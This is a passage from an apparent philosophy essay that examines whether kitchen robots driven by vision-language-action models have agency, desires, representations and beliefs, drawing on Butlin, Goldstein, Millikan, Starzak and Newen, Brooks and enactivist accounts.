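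$$\delta = R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward just received, and $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of how much reward will follow from doing $a$ in situation $s$. $Q(s',a')$ is the same estimate for the best action $a'$ in the next situation $s'$, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for a little less. The software then moves $Q(s,a)$ in the direction of the error.

Suppose a chair blocks the robot's way to the sink. The reward is 1 when the bowl lands in the sink and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and all the estimates start at 0. The robot happens to push the chair aside and then carries the bowl to the sink. Carrying the bowl earns 1, so its error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and if the software corrects the estimate by the full error, the estimate for carrying rises to 1. The next time the robot pushes the chair, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The estimate for pushing the chair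 rises to 0.9, although pushing it has never earned a reward, because it lets the robot carry the bowl to the sink.

R-Max keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of rewards, and looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Monte Carlo control averages the total reward that followed each action. Butlin counts systems that use either method as agents. He excludes a planner whose programmers gave it a finished model of its world, because it has learned nothing. He also excludes most systems that only learn which of several slot machines pays best, because their choices don't change what they face next.

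In supervised learning, the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and the system's output has no effect on which input comes next. Imitation learning of the kind that produced π0.5 fits this description, because the demonstrations were recorded before training began and the network's predictions could not affect what happened in them. Butlin considers a similar case, in which engineers use supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's behaviour exactly, and he denies that the copy is an agent. The original behaves as it does because it learned from the results of its actions, whereas the copy behaves that way because its training data gave those outputs as correct. For the copy, he writes, talk of instrumental value is only "an interpretative gloss". Likewise, π0.5 would move a chair because people did so in the demonstrations, even though those people did it to reach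 the sink.

This implies that two robots could have identical weights and clear up identical kitchens, yet only one of them would be an agent. Butlin accepts this odd consequence. On his view, an action is an output with the right kind of causal history. A reinforcement learner therefore remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, while a perfect replica of a person that formed by chance in a swamp would not be one yet. This distinction is of little use to someone who only wants to predict what a robot will do next. *Discovering Agents* offers a criterion that doesn't depend on history in this way, which is that an agent would adapt if circumstances changed. A rock may be the right size to slow the water in a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The two identical robots would get the same result if we tested them by changing the effects of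 their actions.

Other philosophers doubt that the two kinds of learning differ so sharply. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that supervised learning underlies game-playing agents as well as language models, and that the main difference is how much work it takes to produce the feedback. Butlin could reply that this work is what he cares about, since it consists of tracing a later success back to the move that led to it. If so, whether some part of a training method did this tracing matters more than what the method is called.

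That makes π0.7 a borderline case. The quality scores in its prompts gave the network some information about which actions belong to attempts that go well. This is a bit like Monte Carlo control, which also evaluates an action by what followed it. But the preference for good attempts still comes from whoever writes the prompt.

Engineers have also refined VLAs with reinforcement learning proper. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning* (2026) addresses the problem that a robot trained by imitation is limited to what its demonstrations contain and cannot improve from its own experience. The project trained versions of π0 and π0.5 to make several robots work together. In one stage, the software identified each robot's contribution to past attempts and trained the VLA further only on the contributions that did better than expected. The last stage froze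 the VLA and used reinforcement learning to choose the noise from which it generates movements. The whole procedure raised average success by 23.1% and 16.4% on two sets of benchmark tasks, and by 44% on real tasks with two robot arms. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) pairs a large VLA with a small "edit policy" for jobs that need quick reactions, such as balancing a ball or kicking one in table football.

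With methods like these, much of what the robot does may still come from imitation. Suppose the component that picks the noise has learned that the robot drops the bowl less often on the way to the sink when it grips the left rim. On Butlin's account, the robot would now choose the left rim for what that choice makes possible, but the way its fingers close might still be copied from people. A single movement could therefore be partly action and partly imitation. The theory allows this, but it makes "is this robot an agent?" a rather coarse question.

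Butlin has also come to count more kinds of learning toward agency. In 2022, he held that a language model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, his later paper on language agents treats such models as borderline cases, because they can also learn from what is in their prompt. The paper counts any system as an agent if it can systematically change itself in response to information about its goals, so that it becomes more likely to reach them. Reflexion, a language-model system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results, clearly qualifies. A kitchen robot might also qualify if it wrote "wet bowls slip, use both arms" in a file and consulted the file next time, even if it had learned all its movements by imitation.

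### Choosing by outcomes or by habit

A system can learn the instrumental value of its actions and still be unable to say, so to speak, what they are for. In the chair example, the robot ends up with a single number for pushing the chair, and nothing in that number refers to bowls or sinks. Its control is habitual. A goal-directed system would instead work out the value of each action from its possible outcomes:

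$$EV(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,V(o)$$

The expected value of an action $a$ is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes $o$, each multiplied by the probability of $o$ given $a$.

Suppose that when the robot carries a bowl, the bowl ends up in the sink nine times out of ten and on the floor once. A bowl in the sink is worth 10, a bowl on the floor −10, and leaving the bowl where it is 0. The expected value of carrying is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, so the robot carries the bowl. Then somebody fills the sink with drain cleaner, and a bowl in the sink is now worth −5. A goal-directed robot that has this information recalculates 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−10) = −5.5 and leaves the bowl where it is. A robot under habitual control has only the stored 8. If each new result moves that number halfway towards the value the robot just received, it falls to 1.5 after one trip and to −1.75 after a second,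 so the robot puts two bowls into the drain cleaner before it stops.

Experiments on rats use the same difference. In the classic design, which the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues developed in the early 1980s, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever and makes the pellets unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat some and then giving it an injection that makes it ill. When the lever returns, pressing it no longer delivers pellets. If it did, the rat could find them disgusting and gradually learn to press less, even if pressing were only a habit. A rat that presses less from the start has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are bad. Rats do press less after moderate training, but they tend to carry on pressing after much longer training.

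A related experiment, described in the forum post *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, changes how hungry the animal is instead of changing the food, and tests whether the animal's behaviour takes this into account. Rats that learned to press a lever while hungry may keep pressing when they are full, until they have tasted the food on a full stomach. The post gives a similar example of its author's children, who get grumpy after missing a meal and are then astonished at the first bite. *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (Butlin, 2017) uses experiments of this kind to distinguish desires from basic drives such as the drive for food. If this is right, a bodily need is at most a source of desires, and the lack of one in a robot doesn't by itself show that the robot can't have desires.

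A devaluation test for the kitchen robot would need similar precautions. Telling it "don't put bowls in the sink" would prove little, since a network can map those words onto different movements as directly as it mapped the old ones. The instruction should stay the same, say "clear up the kitchen", and the robot should learn about the drain cleaner as a fact. Because π0.5 has nowhere to store such a fact between tasks, it would have to appear in the prompt or be visible in the picture. The experimenter would also have to check that no demonstration showed people avoiding a sink in that state. Only the first trip would count, because after that the robot would have experienced the new outcome. A goal-directed robot should at once stop carrying bowls to the sink, sliding plates into it and tipping mugs into it, while still taking wrappers to the bin. If it stopped putting bowls in the sink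 but continued with plates, it would probably have learned something about bowls and not about the sink.

SayCan's value functions would probably fail this test. The robot can place a bowl in a sink full of drain cleaner as reliably as in an empty one, so the predicted chance of success would stay high, and any change of plan would have to come from the language model. π0.5's result is harder to predict. Its backbone learned from web text in which people presumably avoid drain cleaner, so the robot might choose a different subtask. But its training didn't assign values to outcomes, so if it consistently passed with bowls, plates and mugs, that would suggest the network had developed a way of valuing outcomes on its own.

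Butlin doesn't require goal-directed control for agency. He says that his account of goals isn't about the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour, so a robot that runs on stored action values can have goals in his sense. He gives a higher status to systems that search ahead with a model of their environment, arguing in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) that they may reasonably count as acting for reasons. Liljeholm (2021) thinks that theories of goal-directed behaviour are unsuitable as accounts of agency because they conflate how good outcomes are with how far those outcomes depend on the action. If the bowl slid into the sink whatever the robot did, the formula above would give every action a high expected value, even though the robot would control nothing.

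### Whether having a goal amounts to wanting

A robot that passes the devaluation test has a goal by anyone's standards. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing AI systems go further and plausibly have desires. Their main examples are language agents, which combine a language model with software that stores observations, plans and goals as sentences and feeds the relevant ones back to the model. Some of these agents operate in Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Park and colleagues built in 2023. One had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan.

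Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then apply the leading theories of desire to language agents. Representationalists hold that wanting something means having an internal representation of it with the right causal powers. In a language agent, a stored sentence can be that representation, so they conclude that the agent's language of thought is English. The party planner also has the disposition to act that the most widely held theory requires. For followers of Dennett, it is enough that an observer can make sense of the planner's behavior by attributing the desire to it. The main exceptions are theories that tie desire to conscious pleasure. The argument would also apply to a kitchen robot whose planner keeps a file with the line "You want the counter clear". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention PaLM-E, a Google system that controls a mobile robot, as a sign that language agents needn't be limited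 to text worlds.

They also need to exclude puppets. According to the lecture slides on the debate, they propose that something has no mental states of its own if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This excludes a remote-controlled robot arm. It probably doesn't exclude an arm running π0.5, because the people who recorded the demonstrations had no beliefs about the particular bowl or counter in front of it.

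In 1993, the philosopher Warren Quinn invented a case that threatens the widely held theory. As *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) summarises it, a man called Radioman is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The theory implies that he wants the radios on, but most people would hesitate to say so. Quinn thought this was because Radioman had no sense that a playing radio was good. One can also say that his disposition has no connection with anything else he cares about. The kitchen robot seems troublingly similar. It moves bowls to sinks reliably and with some skill, but it would give up nothing else by stopping.

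Butlin takes the second view. According to the slides, he accepts that language agents represent their goals, and thinks this brings them a step closer to desire than animals, whose goals are only implicit in what rewards them. But he adds two conditions. The first is that the goals must figure in practical reasoning, a process whose success depends on whether it picks actions that serve the goals. A language model is trained to continue text. It may have learned practical reasoning in the process, or it may only continue the text as a person with that goal would, and Butlin regards this as an open empirical question. A similar question arises for π0.5's subtask phrases, which imitate the steps people wrote down.

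Butlin's second condition concerns where desires come from. People's desires change through processes that tend to make them fit together. A shared reward system shapes many of them, frustration makes people drop the hopeless ones, and reflection leads people to endorse some and suppress others. Shea's coherence requirement concerns the mechanisms that keep an agent's goals consistent, whereas Butlin's condition concerns a history that tends to produce consistency. Butlin thinks the Smallville agents fail this condition because their designers wrote their goals and the agents reflect only on their memories. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say instead that the agents' goals can evolve over time and that their reflection includes drawing general conclusions about their values. Part of this dispute is therefore about how the software works, and reading the logs could settle that part. The kitchen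 robot is an easier case because its instruction comes from a person and doesn't change until the person types another.

It is less clear that wanting requires such a history. People get sudden cravings that fit with nothing else in their lives, and we still say that they want the thing. The slides suggest that the second condition may just describe typical human desires, or may exist to give the right answer about machines. Another way to handle Radioman is to accept that he has a desire but deny that it matters. According to *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire*, many philosophers who think that a life goes well when desires are satisfied count only "genuine" desires, which excludes compulsions. But that reply is about welfare, and it leaves open whether a robot wants anything.

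Bradley (2025), in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, criticises the earlier step, arguing that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents give grounds to doubt that they have beliefs and desires of the relevant kind. He also argues that the debate needs to engage more with philosophical and scientific work on what such states are. The kitchen robot's file illustrates this kind of worry. The line "You want the counter clear" has a meaning in English, but that meaning doesn't determine what the line does in the system. If the robot behaved the same way after someone changed the line to "You want the counter full", the line would not be a desire. The stored text is therefore evidence of where to look for a desire, but someone still has to change the text and observe the robot's behaviour to test whether it functions as one.

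*Desire homuncularism* sets a more unusual condition, that a genuine mind's goals must be made up of what its parts care about. A volunteer club's aims shift as members join or leave, but a company still aims at profit after it replaces an employee. By this standard, π0.5 is like the company, because engineers could replace its action expert with a better one and the goal would still be to put dishes in the sink. But a person with a new hip also keeps her old goals, so the argument needs a way to specify which parts count.

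Several of these disagreements may arise because "desire" covers more than one thing. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, holds that many philosophers confuse desires that involve feeling with goal states, which are quite distinct. Nearly all the candidate motivations in robots are goal states. Two people may therefore agree about the robot itself but disagree about whether it wants anything, because one thinks of wanting as a felt pull, which the robot lacks, and the other thinks of it as being set on an outcome.

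Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's reward theory defines desire in terms of learning rather than feelings or movements. They hold that to desire something is to treat it as a reward, where a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. In their example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, takes a step back at the right moment, and his partner smiles. If the smile makes his brain release a learning signal that strengthens what he just did, then he wanted the smile, or something it stands for, such as her approval. On this theory, Radioman does not desire to turn on radios, because turning them on does not trigger this kind of learning in him.

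The brain's reward system computes both the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects, and learns from the difference. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the first computation, but Pober thinks they should be identified with the second. He imagines Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs but eats one to be polite and loves it. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along, because her brain was already disposed to find the taste rewarding. On Pober's theory, she wants them once her reward system expects them to be good. He argues that the choice between the theories also affects how responsible addicts are for what they do, because in addiction the brain keeps predicting more reward from the drug than the drug delivers.

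The choice between these versions matters for robots whose training has ended. A VLA that learned purely by imitation has no desires on either version. One that engineers are refining by reinforcement learning might have some during training, although a script outside the network, or a person pressing a button, often determines what counts as a reward. Once engineers freeze the weights and deploy the robot, it no longer learns from success, so on the original theory its desires would seem to end. On Pober's version, they could survive if the robot still computes expected rewards as it works. Many robots wouldn't, since engineers often run the value-estimating network only during training.

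Pober raises a further problem for Arpaly and Schroeder with a modified Radioman, whose reward system responds when he turns on a radio and to nothing else. The reward theory implies that he wants the radios on, though he seems almost as strange as the original. A robot that learns only from a reward for bowls in the sink is in much the same position. Defenders of the theory can accept that the robot wants bowls in the sink, or they can require that a desire have some connection with other desires, which would bring them close to Butlin's second condition.

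## When an internal state counts as a representation

To avoid a sink full of drain cleaner, a robot needs both a preference between outcomes and internal states that represent the sink, the bowl and their locations. Many of its internal states vary with the bowl, but most of these don't represent it. For example, the robot's arm bends slightly when it lifts a heavy bowl. An engineer could work out the bowl's weight from the bend, but the bend doesn't represent the weight for the robot, because the robot doesn't use the bend.

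The philosopher William Ramsey asks what job a state has to do in a system to count as a representation, and he wants an answer before anyone asks what the state represents. His main worry, as Ward (2026) describes it in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, is that scientists often call a state a representation because something in the environment reliably triggers it. The immune system reacts reliably to infections, but nobody thinks its job is to represent them. If every reliable reaction counted, the claim that robots have representations would be true but uninteresting. Some philosophers reply that a mere detector can be a representation if it belongs to a larger cognitive system.

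Engineers use the word "representation" more freely. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange, Richmond and colleagues (2026) say that computer scientists mainly want representations that help a system do well at its tasks. Baker and colleagues, who come from several fields, suspect that no single definition would satisfy even all of them. Nina Poth and Annika Schuster go further, arguing that the concept used in AI differs from the one in cognitive science over content, use and the ability to misrepresent, according to Sprevak and Fallon's summary in *Intro to the Symposium*. So when a robotics paper mentions a network's "learned representation" of a kitchen, it is still an open philosophical question whether the network's internal state counts as a representation.

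### The bowl on four theories

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) survey the leading theories of representation in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and argue that language models meet the main conditions of each. Those models mostly process text, but the same theories apply to a pattern of activity in a VLA that occurs when the bowl is on the left of the counter.

Informational theories start from probability. On Dretske's strict definition, a pattern $s$ carries the information that the bowl is on the left only if, given normal background conditions,

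$$P(\text{left}\mid s)=1.$$

Other philosophers require only that $s$ make it more likely that the bowl is on the left, so that $P(\text{left}\mid s)>P(\text{left})$. If the bowl is there half the time in general and 95% of the time when the pattern occurs, the pattern meets this weaker definition. It meets Dretske's only if something abnormal, such as a dirty lens, accounts for the other 5%. Information is common under either definition, and even the bend in the arm carries some. Dretske's definition also implies that a state can't carry false information. He dealt with this problem by saying that a state represents what it carried information about while the system was learning. If the pattern occurred with bowls during training, it can still represent a bowl when a hat on the counter triggers it.

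Jerry Fodor explained the same mistake in terms of its causes. Hats set off the pattern only because bowls do and hats look a bit like bowls. If the network stopped responding to bowls, it would stop responding to hats as well, but it could learn to ignore hats and still respond to bowls. The pattern is therefore about bowls and misrepresents the hat. Causal theories like this are hard to apply to a language model that has never had contact with a bowl, and Goldstein and Levinstein have to appeal to a longer chain, from bowls to texts about bowls to the model. A robot largely avoids the problem because light from the bowl reaches its cameras. Fodor also required a representation to affect what the system does, and the bend in the arm does not.

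Structural theories compare a representation to a map. Suppose the network's patterns for two bowl positions 10 centimetres apart are more alike than its patterns for positions 40 centimetres apart, and the pattern for a point halfway between two others lies roughly halfway between theirs. The patterns then mirror the layout of the counter. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar for real places in Llama-2, a language model trained on text alone. Such a map might help a robot reach a spot where no demonstrator ever put a bowl, by treating the spot as lying between two familiar ones. But a row of cups on the same counter would have the same layout, so structure alone can't make the patterns represent bowls rather than cups. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this and suggest combining structure with other conditions.

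According to teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function. A toad has visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection kept them because they helped toads catch flies. On one such theory, these states represent small, dark, moving objects. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training also selects, because weights that reduce the error tend to persist. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in a chosen direction. If so, a pattern in π0.5 could have the function of tracking the bowl if doing so helped the network match the demonstrators' movements. This doesn't require reward, so a robot could have representations in this sense even though Butlin would deny that it is an agent.

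It is harder to say exactly what the pattern is for. In the recordings, the bowl nearly always stood where the demonstrator's gripper ended up. Training would have kept a pattern that tracked either the bowl's position or the gripper's final position, so it is hard to decide between the two using a theory based on past success.

### Why being readable is not enough

Researchers can often read the position of an object from a network's activity with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained for the purpose. On an informational theory, a successful probe is fairly good evidence that the network represents that position. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They used probes on the model's internal activity to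 classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

But a probe could succeed even if the model did not track the board. The model's activity might preserve only the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and compute the board from that list. The model might also track the board in one way while the probe picked up another trace that the model never used. With a robot model such as π0.5, a probe could also give the bowl's position correctly by reading the position of the arm, because the model takes in the robot's joint positions and the gripper is right above the bowl late in a reach.

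Li and colleagues therefore edited Othello-GPT's activity so that the probe would decode a different board. The model then predicted moves that fit the edited board, even when those moves were illegal in the actual game. So the model was using the information the probe had decoded, although later work suggests that Othello-GPT combines a model of the board with thousands of narrow rules of thumb.

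Researchers disagree about how a system has to use a state for it to count as a representation. Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer argue that a chain of causes often explains brain activity as well as a representation would. They want evidence about how higher-level computations consume the state. The philosopher Tyler Burge looks at how the system produces it. He closely associates representation with perceptual constancy, the ability to register something as the same while its effect on the senses changes. As the gripper descends, the bowl fills more of the wrist camera's image, but a state that represents where the bowl stands on the counter should stay the same. Butlin's *Representation and the active consumer* (2020) rejects constancy as a general requirement, arguing that even a simple sensor can produce representations if the system consumes them in the right way. A robot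 might well get by without Burge's kind of constancy, because an arm that constantly tracked the distance from its gripper to the bowl could pick the bowl up without locating it on the counter.

Nearly everyone agrees that an internal state counts as a representation only if it can be wrong. Miłkowski argues in *Representationalism and Rationality* that we need misrepresentation to explain certain failed actions and how agents learn from their mistakes. Suppose a robot reaches for a bowl and closes its gripper five centimetres too far to the left. Either its internal state had the bowl's position wrong, or the position was right and the wrist slipped. If correcting the internal state makes the next grasp succeed, the first explanation was probably right, and that explanation makes sense only if the state could be false.

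### States that describe and direct at once

So far the bowl pattern has had only the detective's role of matching how things are. Millikan (1995) argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that one state can also have the shopper's role of directing action, and names such states after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her simplest example is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call is descriptive because it works properly only if there is food, and directive because its function is to bring the chicks to it. The chicks respond to the call directly, without first inferring what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat.

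A hidden state in a VLA may work in much the same way. One pattern could mean both that the rim of the bowl is 30 centimetres to the left and that the arm should reach there, and the action expert could turn it directly into a reach. Imitation learning seems quite likely to produce such states, because it trains the network to turn images into movements and doesn't require a purely descriptive record of the kitchen in between. Millikan thinks states of this kind are more primitive than beliefs and desires. Only a more advanced system can store facts it has no use for yet, or goals it doesn't yet know how to reach.

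*Against representations with two directions of fit* (2014), a paper on the ontology of institutions, denies that anything can both describe and direct. One reason to think so is that if a single list were both the shopper's instructions and the detective's record, and it disagreed with the basket, it would be unclear whether to correct the list or the basket. The hen's call avoids this difficulty because it has two contents. If there is no food, the description is false, and if the chicks stay where they are, the directive is unfulfilled. But Millikan thinks human intentions also do both, directing what we do and describing what we will do with the same content. The objection is harder to answer in that case.

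The subgoal images in π0.7 look like intentions of this sort, because they are trained as predictions and used as targets. On Millikan's account, though, a state is descriptive only if whatever uses it needs it to be true. A robot would be using a picture of the bowl in the sink as a description of the future if it consulted the picture to plan its next job, but as a directive if it only moved towards what the picture shows.

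It can also be hard to tell a directive from a description of what would be good to do. Butlin's *Directive Content* (2021) addresses this problem and defends a stricter view than the default of what makes a state an instruction. In SayCan, the score of 0.48 for "pick up the bowl" looks more like an estimate of how suitable that step is, because the software still has to compare it with the other scores. Once the software has chosen a step, that step's label starts the skill and seems to be an instruction.

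Ward would ask whether an instruction such as "Pick up the bowl" can bring about its outcome in different ways. A nerve cell in the spine can make a muscle contract in only one way, so Ward calls it a trigger, not a representation. A state in a monkey's motor system that leads to grasping is a representation if it can do so with different fingers or from different starting positions. "Pick up the bowl" would count as a representation if it led the robot's arm to the near rim when the far one was blocked.

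This seems to contradict a tradition, going back to David Lewis, on which a signal is more of an instruction the more rigidly it fixes what the receiver does. Ward suggests that the two views are compatible if the signal fixes the outcome rather than the movements that lead to it. She admits that it is harder to decide how finely to divide up behaviour. When the bowl is heavy, the simple controllers in π0 apply more current to reach the same joint angle. If that counts as a different behaviour, even a target angle for one joint is a representation. Ward considers letting the purpose of the explanation decide, or counting only differences that matter to the part of the system that uses the state, but she concedes that both replies need more work.

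### When a representation becomes a belief

If describing the world and directing action can be closely linked, a belief needs some independence from what its owner wants. Starzak and Newen (2020) make this their central condition in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*. If Harry believes the sun is shining, he may go to the beach to get a tan or stay home to protect his skin, depending on what he wants. By contrast, an ant that smells oleic acid on a dead nestmate carries it out of the nest, and we can predict this without knowing anything about the ant's goals.

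Learning alone doesn't supply this independence. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. It can learn that a particular person is harmless, but it still puts on the same performance for anything it classifies as a predator. Starzak and Newen conclude that the bird has learned when to start a fixed routine and that its representation of predators remains a pushmi-pullyu state. By the same reasoning, a VLA that recognised hundreds of new bowls and reached for every one would still have a pushmi-pullyu representation of bowls.

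*What it means when animals have beliefs* (Ruhr University Bochum, 2020) describes food-hiding birds that first go for the worms they have hidden, which they prefer, but go to the peanuts instead once enough time has passed for the worms to spoil. Rats can learn that if there is ordinary food in one arm of a maze in the morning, there will be chocolate in another at midday. Starzak and Newen think such behaviour requires separate pieces of information about food, place and time, which the animal can combine in new ways.

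Their full account has three conditions. The system needs informational states that are sufficiently separate from motivation and can combine with various goals and with each other. Those states need some internal structure, typically with elements for objects and their properties. Finally, the system must be sensitive to new information and able to group it by object or situation and adjust its states in light of evidence. These conditions come in degrees. Vervet monkeys have a fixed escape response for each type of predator but use what they know about social relations in many ways, so an animal's states can be more belief-like about some things than about others.

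The obvious test for the kitchen robot is to keep the bowl where it is and change the task. The robot might be told to pick up the bowl, drop an apple into it, or wipe the counter without touching it. If the same internal state gives the bowl's position in each case, that state is fairly belief-like. Success at all three tasks wouldn't prove that there is such a state, since the backbone processes the words and the picture together and might have learned a separate mapping from picture to movement for each instruction. π0.5 also does poorly on the last condition, because it responds to new images but keeps no earlier view of the kitchen to correct. Dung adopts Starzak and Newen's conditions for AI and thinks some reinforcement learners that model the results of their actions might meet them now or soon.

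Davidson would object that the robot can't believe anything about a bowl unless it also has a vast number of other beliefs, such as that bowls hold soup. Starzak and Newen reply that we attribute beliefs to people by much looser standards. A boy comes home crying, and his mother explains that he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Her explanation accounts for the tears even if he doesn't know the teacher is Mexican. Saying that the robot believes the bowl is on the left could be a useful approximation in the same way, as long as we don't infer that it also believes bowls hold soup.

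### Robots that do without

All these theories assume that representations are worth looking for in a robot. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that representations only get in the way of most of what robots need to do. He criticised the practice of building a central model of the room, planning in it and then acting. His own robots had layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors, and took new sensor readings whenever they needed information about the world.

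Herbert, a robot from Rodney Brooks's laboratory at MIT, collected empty drinks cans from people's offices. One module steered the body until it faced a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to move when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. No part of the machine kept a record of a can, although an observer would naturally say that Herbert knew there was one in front of it.

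The philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar case with the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms rise and close a valve, which slows it down. Van Gelder's test is whether describing the angle of the arms as a representation of the speed explains anything that the mechanics don't, and he doubts that it does. Ward agrees, at least about directive content, because the arms can move the valve in only one way.

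That same year, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks that this kind of control would fail when a task depended on things the robot couldn't currently sense. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio later called such tasks "representation-hungry". If somebody shuts the bowl in a cupboard, Herbert's method offers no way to go straight to it. Neither does π0.5's, unless the robot guesses from its training that bowls belong in cupboards. Clark and Toribio also included tasks that require a system to treat very different-looking things alike. "Put the dishes in the sink" is one of these, since a fork looks nothing like a bowl. A VLA that can do it with unfamiliar dishes probably has some internal state that groups them together.

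VLAs therefore fall between Herbert and the machines Brooks was criticizing. π0.5 looks at the kitchen again before every chunk of movement, much as Brooks recommended. But a single network handles thousands of instructions, which would be hard to do with a separate reflex for each. Brooks was right that a robot's competence doesn't prove it has representations, but his examples can't show that a particular network has none. To find out, we have to look at the network's states.

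### What to look for

Each theory would count a different observation as evidence that a state represents the bowl's position, and each observation has a rival explanation.

| Account | Observation in its favour | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | A simple probe reads the bowl's position from the state, in kitchens that were not used to train the probe | The probe is reading the position of the arm |
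| Causal | Editing the state as if the bowl were further left makes the arm reach further left | The edit changed a movement command |
| Structural | Nearby positions have similar patterns, and the robot relies on this to reach new positions | The patterns map the gripper's path |
| Teleosemantic | During training, the state came to track the bowl because that reduced the error | Training kept it for tracking something that coincided with the bowl |
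| Starzak and Newen on belief | The same state guides the robot in new tasks with different goals | Each instruction has its own route from picture to movement |

The teleosemantic observation requires saved copies of the network from different stages of training. The causal observation and the one about belief could come from a single experiment. An experimenter edits the state as if the bowl were 20 centimetres to the left of its actual position, then varies the instruction. If the state represents the bowl's position, the robot should drop an apple on the counter to the left when told to put it in the bowl. When told to wipe the counter without touching the bowl, it should steer the sponge around an empty patch and knock into the bowl. A command to reach left could explain the misplaced apple, but it would hardly make the robot avoid the empty patch.

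## Whether agency requires a living body

A robot could pass every test described so far and still be unaffected by its own failures. Suppose it represents the bowl's position, aims to get the bowl into the sink and changes its plan when the sink is full of drain cleaner. If the bowl then smashes on the floor, the robot carries on exactly as before, whereas a bacterium that swims away from its food starves. Some philosophers think this difference is why the bacterium is an agent and the robot isn't.

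Most arguments that agency requires a living body come from enactivism, which explains the mind through a body's dealings with its surroundings rather than through internal representations. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set three conditions for agency. Individuality means that the system itself produces the difference between it and its surroundings. Interactional asymmetry means that it is a source of activity and doesn't just undergo what happens to it. Normativity means that it regulates this activity by norms that come from its own organisation.

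A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism keeps rebuilding the membrane that separates it from the water, and the membrane holds the metabolism together. Without sugar this process stops, so sugar is good for the bacterium whatever any observer thinks. The bacterium also changes how its flagella rotate, which takes it to where there is more sugar. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors follow no norm of hers, so they aren't actions. A kitten gets what it needs when its mother pulls it close to warm it, but the mother is the one acting.

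Asymmetry is the hardest of the three to pin down. It can't just mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, since somebody diving off a cliff and somebody falling off it move in nearly the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on the idea that an agent changes the terms of its interaction with the world:

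$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q$$

The first two equations are symmetrical, in that the state of the system, $S$, and the state of the environment, $E$, each change in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions $Q$. In the last equation, the system alters one of those conditions, $p$, during some period $T$. The diver does this by jumping. The kitchen robot seems to do it by closing its gripper, because from then on the bowl moves with the arm. But the definition also requires the change to help maintain some of the processes that make up the system, and gripping a bowl doesn't help maintain the robot.

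### From chatbots to kitchen robots

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply these conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT and conclude that the models aren't agents. People build and maintain the model, and it is hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text passing through, the operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which is unaffected by what it computes. The model's norms come from an error score that engineers chose, and answering badly doesn't threaten its existence.

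As further evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier answers when asked, but doesn't notice them unprompted. This is less true now, since models trained to reason at length often correct themselves partway through an answer. Their main argument still holds, because a model can catch a wrong sum without having anything at stake in the result. They think language models only partly fail the asymmetry requirement. A prompt starts the model, but each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so it has some influence over what it responds to.

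They consider it too early to judge robots that run on this technology, but we can apply the conditions to the kitchen robot. It meets the asymmetry condition better than a chatbot does. Each movement changes what its cameras pick up next, and the robot keeps responding to those changes without a new prompt, although somebody has to start it.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that having a casing isn't enough to make a robot an individual. They say people call robots agents only because the parts are fixed together and move as a unit, and because the whole does something its designer finds useful. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" because they are useful together, but nobody thinks a workplace is an agent. The robot neither makes nor repairs its parts. Engineers can also run the same network on another arm, whereas enactivists hold that a mind can't be separated from its body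 the way a worker can be separated from a tool. *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* calls this view "deep embodiment", a term from Di Paolo.

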